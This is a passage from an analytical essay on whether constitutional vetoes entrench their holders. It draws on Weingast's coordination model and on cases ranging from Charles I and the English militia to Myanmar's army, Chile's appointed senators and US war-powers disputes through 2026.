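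The groups can always remove the ruler together, but whether they do depends on what each expects of the other. A clear written limit can change those expectations. Suppose the constitution forbids the ruler to collect a new tax without a vote in parliament. If he collects one anyway, each group can see the breach and knows that the other can see it too. If this raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected payoff from resisting rises from 1.6 to 6.4, above the 2 from giving in. A ruler who foresees this will not collect the tax. The limit has to be clear because people must recognise a breach before they can act together against it, as *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) explains in its account of Weingast.

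The same reasoning applies to the people who carry out a ruler's orders. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that well-known human rights laws can help administrators predict how others will respond when a government asks them to violate rights. This answers Lassalle more directly, since his king could use his cannon only if officers and soldiers obeyed. A ruler may even benefit from limits on himself. Roger Myerson (2008) argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that a leader needs supporters who trust his promises of reward, and that they have more reason to trust him if they can jointly punish him for cheating one of them.

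Clear rules are not enough to restrain a ruler who can buy off one side. In Cason and Mui's game, he can take 6 from A and pass 1 of his gains to B, leaving himself with 8, A with 2 and B with 9. B would get only 7 by helping A resist, so in a single round a selfish B will not help, even though it can see the breach.

Weingast's solution is to repeat the game. Suppose that once either group fails to help the other, the ruler takes from both in every later round and neither resists. B gives up 2 by helping A now, but then gets 8 instead of 2 in each later round. If *d* is the present value of one unit in the next round, B should help when 6*d*/(1 − *d*) > 2, or *d* > 1/4, which even a fairly impatient group would satisfy.

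Laboratory results are less encouraging. *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui 2007) reports an experiment in which students played single rounds of the game. Rulers left both groups alone in only 7 per cent of rounds, and in 25 to 37 per cent when the groups could first tell each other whether they meant to resist. In the 2012 experiment, when the same players met for an unpredictable number of rounds, rulers still took from at least one group 88 per cent of the time without communication and 53 per cent with private messages.

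Repetition helped so little partly because rulers could use it too. When a favoured group helped the victim, rulers often punished that group by making it the next victim, a tactic that Weingast's model leaves out. The experiments support his claim that expectations matter, but they did not test whether a written rule can create those expectations, because the players had only each other's messages to guide them.

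### How a lawful veto can hide a breach

If a rule works by making breaches easy to recognise, a lawful veto may weaken it. Suppose two rulers have parliaments that want to limit the size of the army. The first ruler has no veto, so when parliament passes the limit and he ignores it, everyone can see that he has broken the law. The second ruler vetoes the bill and keeps an army just as large, but he has only done what the constitution allows. Some citizens will call the veto an abuse, others will consider it a normal part of his job, and neither group can be sure what the other thinks. If *p* drops from 0.9 to 0.1 as a result, nobody resists, although the groups have lost as much as before and could still win together.

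This is an inference from Weingast's model, but it explains how a veto could help even a ruler with plenty of soldiers. The veto lets him refuse a limit without giving his opponents an occasion to unite. Bismarck benefited similarly from the gap in the Prussian constitution. He could present governing without a budget as a lawful response to deadlock, and Prussians went on paying their taxes.

A qualified veto is less likely to hide a breach. If Congress overrides an American president's veto and he ignores the resulting law, the breach is plain. An absolute veto would stop the bill from becoming law, so there would be no law for him to ignore.

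Weingast and the economic historian Douglass North had argued in 1989 that the same rule has very different effects depending on whether a ruler can easily revise it, as PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* summarises their article. Lenders, for example, have little reason to trust a king's promise to repay them if he can cancel it.

### What the view predicts

If a veto only reflects power its holder already has, it should disappear or become useless when the holder weakens. Losing the veto should not restrain a holder that is still strong, because that holder would find another way to avoid the rule.

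The American South before the Civil War fits the first prediction fairly well. While slave and free states were equal in number, southern senators could block any federal law against slavery. Weingast argues in *American Civil War Project* that this veto discouraged most northerners from attacking slavery in Congress, since attacks were politically damaging and could not succeed. But the South could keep its veto only if slave states joined the Union as fast as free ones. By 1860 there were 18 free states and 15 slave states. Attempts at a new compromise failed, and southern states began to leave the Union. The veto ended when the balance of power did, though it affected what northerners tried to do while it lasted.

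The view implies that a king such as Charles I of England would lose control of the militia only when his opponents could raise their own forces, and that Myanmar's army would remain dominant even without its constitutional veto. A veto that lasted long after its holder lost power would count against the view. King's consent is not a clear example, because although the monarch has little power left, the ministers who use it are still powerful.

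If a veto only reflects power the holder already has, American presidents who command the armed forces and have enough political support should be about as free to fight wars and declare emergencies whether Congress can stop them by a simple majority or needs two-thirds. Powerful states should reject burdensome international rules even where they have no veto, usually by staying outside the treaty. If they accept such rules without a veto, that is evidence against the view. And when other states get around a veto, for instance by making a treaty among themselves, the former veto holder should behave much as it did before.

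If this view is right, the AI companies with the most capable models, and the computing power and staff to build more, would keep their influence over safety rules whatever formal rights they have. They would lose it only when governments or competitors gained comparable resources. Leading states would likewise keep their influence over any international agreement on AI, whether or not the text gave them a veto.

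Weingast's model predicts a different outcome for holders that lose a veto while they are still strong. Without the veto, they can avoid a rule only by openly breaking it. If the other parties recognise the breach and can act together, even a strong party may start to comply.

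## Do vetoes entrench their holders? Kings and armies

A party that can veto any change to the rules can also block the abolition of its veto. It may therefore keep its position long after losing the soldiers, money or popularity that won it. People who think vetoes entrench their holders expect this to be common, while sceptics expect it to be rare.

Both sides expect a strong veto holder to get its way, so the more useful cases are holders who weakened and holders whose veto was attacked while they were still strong. Kings and armies provide examples of both. For each case, it helps to ask what the holder blocked, how its opponents responded, how the veto ended or survived, and how strong the holder was at the time apart from the veto.

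### Charles I and the English militia

When a rebellion broke out in Ireland in October 1641, England had no standing army to suppress it, only county militias under lords lieutenant whom the king appointed. Many members of Parliament feared that Charles I would turn a new army on them. Their fears grew on 4 January 1642, when he entered the Commons with armed followers to arrest five members for treason. Later that month the Commons asked him to put the Tower of London, the forts and the militia in the hands of people they trusted.

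As Rushworth records in *Historical Collections*, Charles and Parliament nearly reached an agreement. Charles at first called the choice of fort commanders an "inseparable" right of his Crown. In February he replied that he would appoint people whom both Houses recommended, once he knew what powers they would have and for how long. The Houses then sent him a draft ordinance and a list of lords lieutenant. On 28 February he accepted their nominees everywhere except in London and other towns whose charters gave them their own militias.

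But Charles rejected the terms of the appointments. Under the draft, the lieutenants would keep their powers until both Houses decided otherwise. Charles had no part in that decision, so once he assented, he would need the Houses' agreement to recover the militia. He replied that he could not hand over the power "for any indefinite time", and asked for an Act that defined what the lieutenants could do. Each side feared that the other would become entrenched. That spring they had nearly agreed on who should command the militia, but they still disagreed about who could replace the commanders later.

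On 1 March the Houses warned Charles that if he persisted they would take control of the militia by their own authority. He answered that he was too amazed to know what to say, and that he would not alter his reply. Some members of the Commons believed that only the king could command the militia, and others that Parliament could do so without him. Bulstrode Whitelocke, a lawyer, argued that if the law gave the power to anyone, it gave it to the king and Parliament together, because the king could not pay soldiers without the Commons' money. He advised another petition, but according to Rushworth most members preferred to go ahead.

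The Houses passed the ordinance on 5 March. In the draft, "the King, the Lords and Commons" made the ordinance together, and the lieutenants received their orders by the king's authority. In the final text (*An Ordinance of the Lords and Commons in Parliament*, British History Online, 1911), the Lords and Commons acted alone and gave the orders themselves. When Lord Pembroke asked Charles to lend Parliament the militia for a time, Charles replied, "By God, not for an hour."

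The Houses still wanted the king's consent. In April they prepared a militia bill that drew on his suggestions and would have lasted only two years, but he refused that too. According to the Commons journal on British History Online, members heard of this refusal at the same conference where they learned that Sir John Hotham, the governor of Hull, had shut the king out of the town. The Crown kept a large store of arms there.

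On 27 May Charles forbade the militia to muster under the ordinance. The Houses replied on 6 June with the *Declaration of the Houses in Defence of the Militia Ordinance*. They argued that a court's judgment is the king's even if he personally forbids it. Parliament, they said, was his highest court and also his council, so its ordinance carried royal authority although he opposed it. This let the Houses get around his veto while claiming to obey the Crown. The same argument would have covered any measure they considered necessary for the kingdom's safety.

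At the start of June they also sent Charles the Nineteen Propositions, which covered much more than the militia. Privy councillors, senior judges, ministers and fort commanders would need Parliament's approval, as would the tutors and marriages of the king's children. New peers could not sit in the Lords unless both Houses agreed. In return, the Houses offered him a larger permanent income.

In *Propositions Made by Both Houses of Parliament* (1642), Charles I rejected the offer with an answer that two moderate advisers had drafted. He compared the offer to Esau's sale of his birthright for a meal. If he had to choose, he wrote, he would rather approve officials the Houses nominated than nominate officials for them to approve, because they might reject everyone he valued. He also claimed as much right to reject bills as the Houses had to propose them. Without it, he argued, the balance between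 king, Lords and Commons would fail, the Lords would lose their power next, and the Commons would end up with all of it. Hamilton later gave a similar reason for the American president's veto.

By the summer Charles had little money, and in July the navy declared for Parliament. But most of the Lords had joined him, along with many members of the Commons, and he raised an army. His veto may have helped, because he had never approved the ordinance and could tell moderates that Parliament was breaking the law while he was defending it. Even Whitelocke, who stayed with Parliament, had doubted that it could lawfully act without the king. Religion and personal loyalty also brought Charles supporters, so we can't tell how many soldiers joined him because of the veto.

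Charles I lost the war, and his opponents executed him in January 1649. In March the Commons abolished the monarchy and, as he had predicted, the House of Lords. This fits the sceptics' view that Charles could keep the militia only until his opponents had forces of their own. But his son, Charles II, regained the veto in 1660. The new regime treated Parliament's ordinances as void because no king had assented to them, and an Act of 1661 gave the king sole command of the militia. In 1678 Charles II refused a bill that would have kept part of the militia on duty for six weeks, saying that he would not give up control of it for half an hour. He had the veto because army officers and politicians who feared disorder had restored the monarchy with its legal powers, not because holding the veto had enabled his father to keep it.

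Parliament meanwhile had a veto over its own dissolution, under an Act that Charles agreed to in 1641. The Act kept Charles from dissolving Parliament, and the remaining members of the Commons were still sitting in April 1653. It did not protect them from Parliament's own army, and that month Oliver Cromwell's soldiers marched them out of the chamber.

### Queen Anne and the last refusal of assent

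After the revolution of 1688, monarchs needed Parliament's consent to keep an army in peacetime and Parliament's money to fight wars. They could still veto bills, but doing so became riskier. In 1693 William III refused a bill that would have required regular elections. He accepted a similar one the following year, while he depended on Parliament to pay for his war against France.

Queen Anne was the last British monarch to refuse assent to a bill. Early in 1708 both Houses passed a bill to organise a militia in Scotland, which had united with England the year before. Then ministers learned that a French fleet was carrying the exiled Stuart claimant to the throne towards Scotland. They feared that the new militia might fight for him and advised Anne to refuse the bill, which she did on 11 March. Parliament did not resist. Anne was hardly a bound party, since the bill would have armed Scots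 rather than limited her powers. Her refusal also suited the ministers, who had changed their minds too late to stop the bill themselves.

The monarch can still legally refuse assent to a bill, but this power has not entrenched the monarchy. It was last used more than three centuries ago, and monarchs have since lost nearly all control over policy. They came to rely on ministers who commanded a majority in the Commons, and such ministers seldom need the monarch to stop a bill.

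### Norway's king and his ministers

In 1642 the Commons voted to find and punish the people who had advised Charles to refuse the militia ordinance, but the attempt failed. Norway's parliament, the Storting, used the same method against its king in the 1880s and won without a war.

Norway then shared a king with Sweden. Norwegian ministers answered to him and did not take part in the Storting's debates. Liberals wanted to admit them, expecting that ministers who had to defend themselves in the Storting would come to depend on its support. The Storting passed a constitutional amendment to this effect in 1874, 1877 and 1880, with an election before each vote. King Oscar II refused it every time.

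The constitution gave the king a suspensive veto over ordinary laws. If three successive parliaments passed the same bill, it became law without his assent. The constitution did not say whether he could veto constitutional amendments. The king's side claimed an absolute veto over them, while the liberals argued that he had at most the suspensive veto and had now used it up. In June 1880 the Storting declared the amendment valid. The ministers refused to publish it, and no neutral body had the authority to settle the dispute.

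Liberals won a large majority in the 1882 election, and the following year the Storting impeached the ministers. The charges included advising the king to refuse the amendment and obstructing a grant to volunteer rifle clubs. The impeachment court was not neutral either, because it combined Supreme Court judges with members of the Lagting, a smaller division of the Storting that the liberals had filled with their own supporters. In early 1884 the court removed the prime minister, Christian Selmer, and most of his colleagues from office.

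Oscar commanded the Norwegian and Swedish armies, and many liberals expected him to use them. In February 1884 an engineer named Jon Hol published a pamphlet that urged soldiers and civilians to form a ring of rifles around the Storting if it came under threat. The authorities arrested him for insulting the king. Oscar did not send troops. He accepted the ministers' removal and appointed another conservative government, but maintained that the court could not take away his veto. The new government lasted less than three months, and in June he made the liberal leader, Johan Sverdrup, prime minister. The Storting then passed a new version of the amendment and the king approved it, so neither side had to concede the argument about the veto.

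Oscar lost even though he was, on paper, far stronger than Charles I had been, so troop numbers alone do not explain the outcome. Troops are of little use to a king who fears that they may not obey him, or that using them will start a civil war. His ministers were also easier to attack than he was. He could not legally refuse an amendment without them, and after 1884 anyone who became a minister knew that he could lose his office for advising a refusal. This resembles the argument that legal limits can restrain a ruler by changing what his officials expect to happen to them.

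### Why Liechtenstein's voters kept the veto

Liechtenstein has had no army since 1868, yet its prince holds one of the strongest royal vetoes in Europe. No law takes effect without his approval, even if voters have passed it in a referendum. In a March 2003 referendum, Prince Hans-Adam II asked voters to approve constitutional changes that extended his powers to dismiss the government, nominate judges and veto legislation. He said he would move to Austria if they refused. His proposal won 64.32 per cent of the vote, while a rival initiative to reduce his powers won 16.56 per cent.

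The changes of 2003 also let 1,500 citizens start a procedure to abolish the monarchy, which the prince cannot veto. This is a real concession, but it may not help voters who want a prince without a veto. Suppose a voter scores a prince without a veto at 8, a prince with one at 6 and a republic at 3. She needs the prince's consent to get her first choice, because he can veto a limit on his veto. The only change voters can force on him is a republic, which she likes least, so she keeps the prince and his veto.

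Opponents challenged the veto after a dispute about abortion. Before a 2011 referendum on allowing abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy, Hereditary Prince Alois, who acts as regent for his father, said he would veto the law even if voters approved it. Voters narrowly rejected it, so he did not need to use the veto. Campaigners then collected 1,726 valid signatures for a constitutional amendment to stop the prince from vetoing laws that voters had passed. On 1 July 2012, 11,681 people (76.43 per cent) voted against the amendment and 3,602 voted for it. Turnout was almost 83 per cent.

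The amendment would have needed the prince's approval even if it had passed, but voters rejected it, so he never had to decide whether to accept a limit on his own power. Alois had warned that his family would withdraw from politics if the amendment passed. Some people may therefore have voted against it to keep the prince in politics, not because they supported his veto, and we cannot tell from the result how many did so.

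The prince's strength was mostly popularity and private wealth. Sceptics can point out that Lassalle counted public opinion among the forces behind a constitution. Those who think vetoes entrench their holders have more trouble explaining this case, because opponents got their vote and lost heavily. A veto that most people want to keep isn't obviously harder to take away than it was to gain, although its holder's threats may be part of why they want to keep it.

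### Myanmar's blocking share

Myanmar's generals had ruled in one form or another for most of the time since 1962, and they wrote a veto into the constitution before allowing an elected parliament. Under the 2008 constitution, which took effect in January 2011, the commander-in-chief chooses serving officers for a quarter of the seats in each house, 110 of 440 in the lower and 56 of 224 in the upper. An amendment needs the votes of more than 75 per cent of all 664 members. The 498 elected members make up exactly 75 per cent, so even an amendment they all supported would need at least one officer's vote. Some provisions also need the approval of more than half of all registered voters in a referendum.

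The army had protections outside parliament too. Serving officers had to head the ministries of defence, home affairs and border affairs, which gave the army control of the police as well as its own troops. The officers in parliament also nominated one of the three candidates for president, and the two losing candidates became vice-presidents.

In 2015 the National League for Democracy, the party of Aung San Suu Kyi, won a landslide. The constitution barred her from the presidency because her sons were foreign citizens, and the army could block any change to that rule. So in April 2016 the party used its ordinary majority to create the post of state counsellor for her, and she led the government from that post. Officers in parliament objected but lost, because their quarter of the votes could stop an amendment but not an ordinary law.

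The NLD tried to weaken the army's veto in March 2020. Its proposals would have reduced the army's seats in stages and let two-thirds of elected members amend the constitution. They won about 400 votes, some 62 per cent of the members then in office, but needed more than 75 per cent. Only minor amendments passed. In the election that November the NLD won 396 of the 476 seats contested, against 33 for the Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP), which is allied to the army.

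On 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to meet, the army detained Suu Kyi and the president, claiming that the election had been fraudulent. The vice-president whom the officers had nominated became acting president, declared an emergency and transferred power to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. The army thus presented the coup as lawful by using a position that its constitution had given it. Few of its opponents accepted this, and mass protests grew into a civil war.

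The veto was intact at the time of the coup, and the NLD could not have removed it with its 396 members or even with all 498 elected seats. Sceptics can therefore argue that the army's power came from its soldiers and that the veto was merely convenient. It was still valuable, because the army used it in March 2020 to defeat a popular reform without breaking any law. The coup also counts against the view that a bound party's consent makes rules stable, since the army overthrew a government produced by rules that it had written itself and could veto changes to.

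The authorities dissolved the NLD in 2023. Elections in three phases between December 2025 and January 2026 gave the USDP 231 seats in the lower house and 108 in the upper. With the 166 officers, the army and its allies have 505 of the 664 seats, or 76 per cent. The army could once only stop amendments, but with its allies it can now pass those that need no referendum. Min Aung Hlaing became president in 2026. The army has a stronger legal position than it did in 2020, but it controls less of the country.

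### Chile's appointed senators

Chile's armed forces also wrote their own protections while in power, but they lost them peacefully. General Augusto Pinochet's regime held a referendum on its constitution in 1980, without electoral registers and with restrictions on its opponents. The constitution provided for nine appointed senators, four of them former commanders of the armed services and the police. An elected president could not dismiss the serving commanders without the agreement of the National Security Council, where the commanders had a majority. The council also chose the four military senators and some of the Constitutional Court's judges.

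In October 1988 voters rejected another term for Pinochet. The opposition negotiated constitutional reforms with the outgoing regime rather than wait until it took office, when it would have faced the constitution's full barriers to amendment. Voters approved the reforms by a large majority in July 1989. The number of elected senators rose from 26 to 38, which reduced the weight of the nine appointed ones. The Security Council gained another civilian member, so the commanders no longer outnumbered the civilians. The reforms kept the appointed senators and the commanders' protection from dismissal.

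The centre-left coalition that took office in March 1990 had won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats, but the nine appointed senators left it without a majority in the chamber of 47. To abolish the appointed seats by constitutional amendment, it needed three-fifths of the Senate. That would have been 23 votes among the elected senators alone, but it was 29 in the full chamber, so the appointed senators raised the coalition's shortfall from one vote to seven. Governments proposed abolishing the seats several times in the 1990s, and the Senate rejected the proposals.

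But the nine senators could not block an amendment without at least ten others, who came from right-wing parties that benefited from the arrangement. Pinochet remained commander of the army until 1998, when he took a lifetime seat in the Senate as a former president. British police arrested him in London that October at the request of a Spanish judge, and his standing at home never recovered. Eduardo Frei, a former centre-left president, also took a lifetime seat in 2000, and another was due to follow him in 2006. The right could no longer be sure that unelected senators would be on its side.

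In 2005 Chile's Congress passed more than fifty reforms with support from almost all parties. The reforms abolished the appointed and lifetime seats, allowed the president to dismiss commanders, and reduced the Security Council to an advisory role. The last appointed senators left in March 2006. One of them was Julio Canessa, a general from Pinochet's junta whom the council had nominated in 1998. Voters rejected proposed new constitutions in 2022 and 2023, so Chile still has the 1980 constitution, without the protections that the armed forces had written for themselves.

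This is the best evidence of entrenchment among the military cases. The dictatorship's arrangement lasted sixteen years after the dictatorship ended, although the parties that wanted to abolish it won every presidential election in that time. It is less clear how long the arrangement outlasted the army's power. Pinochet was still a threat to elected governments in the early 1990s, and his troops twice staged shows of force in Santiago. If the army's power is taken to have ended with his arrest in 1998, the arrangement outlasted it by about seven years.

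### Six chosen cases

| Holder | What it blocked | What opponents did | What became of the veto | Strength apart from the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles I, 1642 | Parliament's control of the militia | Acted without his assent, then fought | Lost in the war, restored in 1660 | Short of money, but able to raise an army |
| Queen Anne, 1708 | A Scottish militia | Accepted the refusal | Still legal, never used again | Ministers on her side |
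| Oscar II, 1880–1884 | Ministers' attendance in parliament | Impeached the ministers | Gave way without a ruling | Two armies, but lost elections |
| Prince of Liechtenstein, 2012 | Nothing, after threatening to block an abortion law | Forced a referendum on the veto | Kept by 76 per cent of voters | Popular and rich, with no army |
| Myanmar's army, 2020 | Cuts to its seats and its veto | Won elections and used ordinary laws | Survived, though the army seized power anyway | A large army, few votes |
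| Chile's armed forces, 1990–2005 | Removal of the appointed senators | Negotiated and kept winning elections | Ended by agreement | Strong in 1990, much weaker by 2005 |

The holder's strength predicts the outcome fairly well, but only if strength means soldiers in one case and votes in another. If a sceptic chooses the measure after seeing the result, the theory becomes circular again. Norway is the hardest case for the theory, because an observer before 1884 would have expected the king to win if they counted troops, but the Storting if they counted votes.

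These six are also well-known cases, and other choices would leave a different impression. Royal vetoes can be less durable than Liechtenstein's case suggests. In December 2008 Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg said he would not approve a law allowing euthanasia, and within about three months parliament had amended the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval. An army's seats can also be less permanent than Myanmar's case suggests. Indonesia's army held 75 of the 500 seats in parliament when President Suharto fell in 1998, 38 after the 1999 election and none from 2004, although it had never had enough seats to block reform alone.

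The cases also leave out the vetoes that worked best. If everyone knows that a king will refuse a bill, nobody may introduce it, and historians will have no refusal to find. Historians can also easily miss holders who gave up a veto without a fight. The six cases can therefore disprove sweeping claims, such as that only force can defeat a king's veto, but they cannot show how often vetoes entrench their holders. A better test would take all the armies that gave up direct rule in some period, with and without a veto over the new constitution, and compare how long each kept its privileges.

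Even that test would have trouble showing that the veto itself protects an army. Armies that can demand a veto are usually stronger than those that cannot, so they would probably keep more of their privileges anyway. Comparing Chile and Myanmar avoids part of this problem, because both armies were strong enough to write their own constitutions. Myanmar's officers voted under orders and could block an amendment by themselves, whereas Chile's generals needed the votes of civilian allies, who eventually changed their minds. This suggests that the design of a veto affects how long it lasts. But the armies also differed in other ways. Myanmar's had been fighting ethnic rebels for decades and presented itself as the only force holding the country together. It might have refused to give up power under Chile's rules too.

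## Do vetoes entrench their holders? The American president, war and emergencies

Kings and armies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much their vetoes mattered. The American presidency allows a closer comparison because the procedure changed while the office stayed much the same. In 1973 Congress gave itself the power to end an unauthorised war by simple majorities, without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court cast doubt on that power, and since then Congress has needed two-thirds of both houses to be sure of stopping a war that a president wants to continue. If vetoes entrench their holders, presidents should have become harder to restrain after 1983, whereas sceptics would expect little difference.

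### The War Powers Resolution

Under the Constitution, Congress declares war and the president commands the armed forces. By 1973 presidents had fought in Korea without a vote in Congress and in Vietnam under a vague 1964 resolution. That June Congress voted to cut off money for the bombing of Cambodia, and President Richard Nixon vetoed the bill. The House voted 241 to 173 to override the veto, 35 votes short of two-thirds. Congress then attached the cut-off to bills that funded the rest of the government, and Nixon accepted an end to the bombing on 15 August.

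Members of Congress wanted a way to stop the next war without needing a two-thirds majority to override a veto or threatening to shut down the government. The War Powers Resolution, which they passed that autumn, requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. He must end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it, though he can take another 30 days to withdraw the troops safely. Under section 5(c), he must withdraw them sooner if both houses tell him to by concurrent resolution. A concurrent resolution needs only a simple majority in each house and, unlike a bill or a joint resolution, does not go to the president, so he cannot veto it.

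In Just Security's *The Court Gutted Congress’s War Power. It’s Time to Give It Back*, a lawyer who worked for the Senate's negotiators recalls that a House negotiator considered section 5(c) the most important part of the War Powers Resolution. The section let Congress end a war with the same majorities it needed to authorise one.

Nixon vetoed the resolution on 24 October 1973. Teaching American History's *The War Powers Resolution and President Richard Nixon’s Veto* reproduces his message, in which he called section 5(c) and the 60-day limit unconstitutional. He argued that only a constitutional amendment could change the powers of a branch of government. He particularly disliked the 60-day limit because it let Congress restrain a president by "doing nothing and sitting still".

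Nixon had understood how the 60-day limit worked. Without it, a war continues until Congress passes a law against it, and the president can veto that law. Under the limit, a war has to stop unless Congress votes to continue it. A president who wants to go on fighting then needs a majority in both houses, and his veto doesn't help him get one.

Congress overrode Nixon's veto on 7 November. The House vote was 284 to 135, four votes more than the two-thirds majority required, and the Senate vote was 75 to 18. Of the 189 House Republicans who voted, 86 voted to override. Nixon was unusually weak at the time. His vice-president had resigned in October, and four days before the veto he had forced out the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal.

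### How *Chadha* brought the veto back

*INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the law let either house of Congress cancel a suspension, and the House of Representatives cancelled his. The Supreme Court ruled that the House had changed Chadha's legal rights, which Congress may do only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president.

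Section 5(c) requires both houses to agree, but that probably doesn't protect it. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) explains that two weeks after *Chadha*, the Court also rejected a law that let both houses together cancel a federal agency's rules. The problem was that the president had no chance to veto the decision.

The Court removed Congress's control over suspensions but left officials with the power to grant them. Justice William Rehnquist objected that Congress would never have given officials that power without keeping control over its use. Courts have since treated most similar laws in the same way, so the executive branch has kept powers that Congress granted on conditions that no longer apply. The National Emergencies Act of 1976, for example, let Congress end a president's emergency by concurrent resolution.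 In 1985 Congress changed this to a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Lawyers use the term "retrieval problem" for the difficulty of taking back a delegated power from someone who can veto its return.

War powers may be different, and the Court has never ruled on section 5(c). A Just Security article argues that *Chadha* should not apply, because the War Powers Resolution gave presidents no new power for Congress to take back, and Congress would be using its own constitutional share of the power over war. Justice Lewis Powell, who agreed with the result in *Chadha* but not the reasoning, mentioned the War Powers Resolution and thought that whether a legislative veto is valid might depend on the context. The article also points out that the resolution went to Nixon and became law over his veto. This argument is weak, since the law in *Chadha* had gone to a president too. The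 legal scholar Scott Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, reports that most lawyers expect section 5(c) would fail in court.

Congress responded in 1983 with a faster procedure for joint resolutions that order a withdrawal. It lets senators force a vote without the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster (a refusal to end debate). The House never adopted a similar procedure, and its members can force votes only on concurrent resolutions. Opponents of a war therefore tend to start with a joint resolution in the Senate and a concurrent resolution in the House.

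### Thirty-four senators

If every member votes, 51 senators and 218 representatives can pass a resolution to end a war. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives. A president can therefore continue a war with the support of either 34 senators or 146 representatives, even if the other chamber opposes him unanimously. The same 34 senators can also keep him in office if the House impeaches him, because conviction also takes two-thirds of the Senate.

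Just Security concludes that it has become harder to leave a war than to enter one, the opposite of what the Constitution's framers wanted. The two decisions are equally hard on paper, since a law that authorises a war also needs the president's signature, but presidents have learned to start wars without asking Congress. They gained this power without a vote, and the veto helps to entrench it because Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to take it away over the president's objection.

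During Donald Trump's first term, Congress passed four resolutions to end an emergency or limit American involvement in a war, and he vetoed all four. Two would have ended the emergency he declared at the Mexican border in February 2019 so that he could spend military construction money on a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. The House passed the first in February and the Senate in March, and both passed the second in September. Another resolution would have ended American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen. The last, passed after he had the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani killed in January 2020, was against fighting Iran without Congress's approval. Each resolution had a majority in both houses, but every attempt to override him failed in the first house that voted.

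| Measure | Override vote | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution, 1973 | House 284–135, Senate 75–18 | 280 and 62 | Became law |
| End of the border emergency, March 2019 | House 248–181 | 286 | 38 short |
| End of support for the war in Yemen, May 2019 | Senate 53–45 | 66 | 13 short |
| End of the border emergency, October 2019 | Senate 53–36 | 60 | 7 short |
| No hostilities with Iran without approval, May 2020 | Senate 49–44 | 62 | 13 short |
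| Annual defence act, December 2020 and January 2021 | House 322–87, Senate 81–13 | 273 and 63 | Became law |

The defence act in the last row limited how much construction money a president could redirect in an emergency. Trump had moved $3.6 billion for the wall, and the new limit was $500 million, or $100 million if all the projects were inside the United States. When he vetoed the act, he objected to this limit, to the plan to rename military bases, and to the lack of a repeal of a law that protects social media companies from lawsuits. Many members would have voted for the act whatever they thought about emergencies, because it raised soldiers' pay and authorised most of the year's military programmes. Anderson explains that opponents of the war in Yemen, who could not override Trump's veto, also put limits on some activities into later defence bills that he had to accept.

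The 60-day limit had been law since 1973, so it did not depend on any of these votes. Anderson (2023), in *The Underappreciated Legacy of the War Powers Resolution*, argues that presidents mostly respected it for half a century. Congress approved the three big wars of that period, against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 and in Afghanistan in 2001. Presidents invaded Grenada and Panama without approval, but finished within 60 days.

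Presidents also weakened the limit through interpretation. It applies to "hostilities", which the law does not define. The Ford administration told Congress in 1975 that the word meant an active exchange of fire with enemy units. In 2011 the Obama administration went further and argued that months of air strikes on Libya did not count, because American forces faced little risk. Presidents could read the word so narrowly because courts seldom hear cases about war and Congress would have needed two-thirds of each house to pass a stricter definition over a veto.

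### Tariffs and the war with Iran in 2026

On 11 February 2026, in Trump's second term, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency he had declared to impose tariffs on Canada. That was 68 votes short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. AP (2026) reported that six Republicans supported the resolution after the Speaker, Mike Johnson, had tried to prevent the vote by changing the rules. Trump warned Republicans that those who opposed tariffs would suffer at the next election, including in primaries. Later that month the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*.

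On 28 February the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, again without approval from Congress. The House rejected a withdrawal resolution by 219 votes to 212 on 5 March. The 60-day limit ran out on 1 May, and Trump wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated", although the navy was still blockading Iran, according to Common Dreams' *If Congress Can No Longer Stop an Unauthorized War* (2026). He based this claim on a ceasefire that had begun in April.

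Several Republicans changed their minds as the war grew less popular. On 3 June the House voted 215 to 208 for a concurrent resolution directing Trump to remove American forces from the hostilities. The Senate adopted it on 23 June by 50 votes to 48. It was the first concurrent resolution under section 5(c) to pass both houses, though both had passed the joint resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020.

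The majority was fragile. Four Republicans supported the resolution, one Democrat opposed it, and two other Republicans were absent. If those two had voted with their party, the resolution would have failed in a 50–50 tie. ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported that the White House blamed the absences and said the resolution had "no significance" because there were no hostilities to withdraw from.

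The next day Trump met Republican senators for lunch and attacked those who had voted for it. He told Bill Cassidy of Louisiana to sit down and called him a lunatic. The vice-president, JD Vance, then invited Cassidy to a briefing at the White House. That night the Senate voted on a nearly identical joint resolution, which would have gone to Trump for his signature. Cassidy voted against it, and Rand Paul of Kentucky voted "present", saying he wanted to give Trump room to negotiate. The resolution failed by 47 votes to 50, as ABC News' *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them* (2026) reported. If both men had voted as they did the day before, the vote would have tied at 49, so Trump benefited from which senators were present as well as from pressure.

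Trump did not obey the resolution that had passed. He declared the ceasefire over, restored the blockade and resumed the bombing, according to Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One*. This looks like good evidence for the sceptics, because he carried on fighting after Congress had used a procedure that he could not veto. But the dispute about section 5(c) made the resolution easier to ignore. In Weingast's model, a limit works when everybody can recognise a breach. Trump's opponents said that he was breaking the law, the White House said that the law was invalid, and no court had settled the question in the 43 years since *Chadha*. The resolution might have restrained him more if he had been plainly violating a valid statute.

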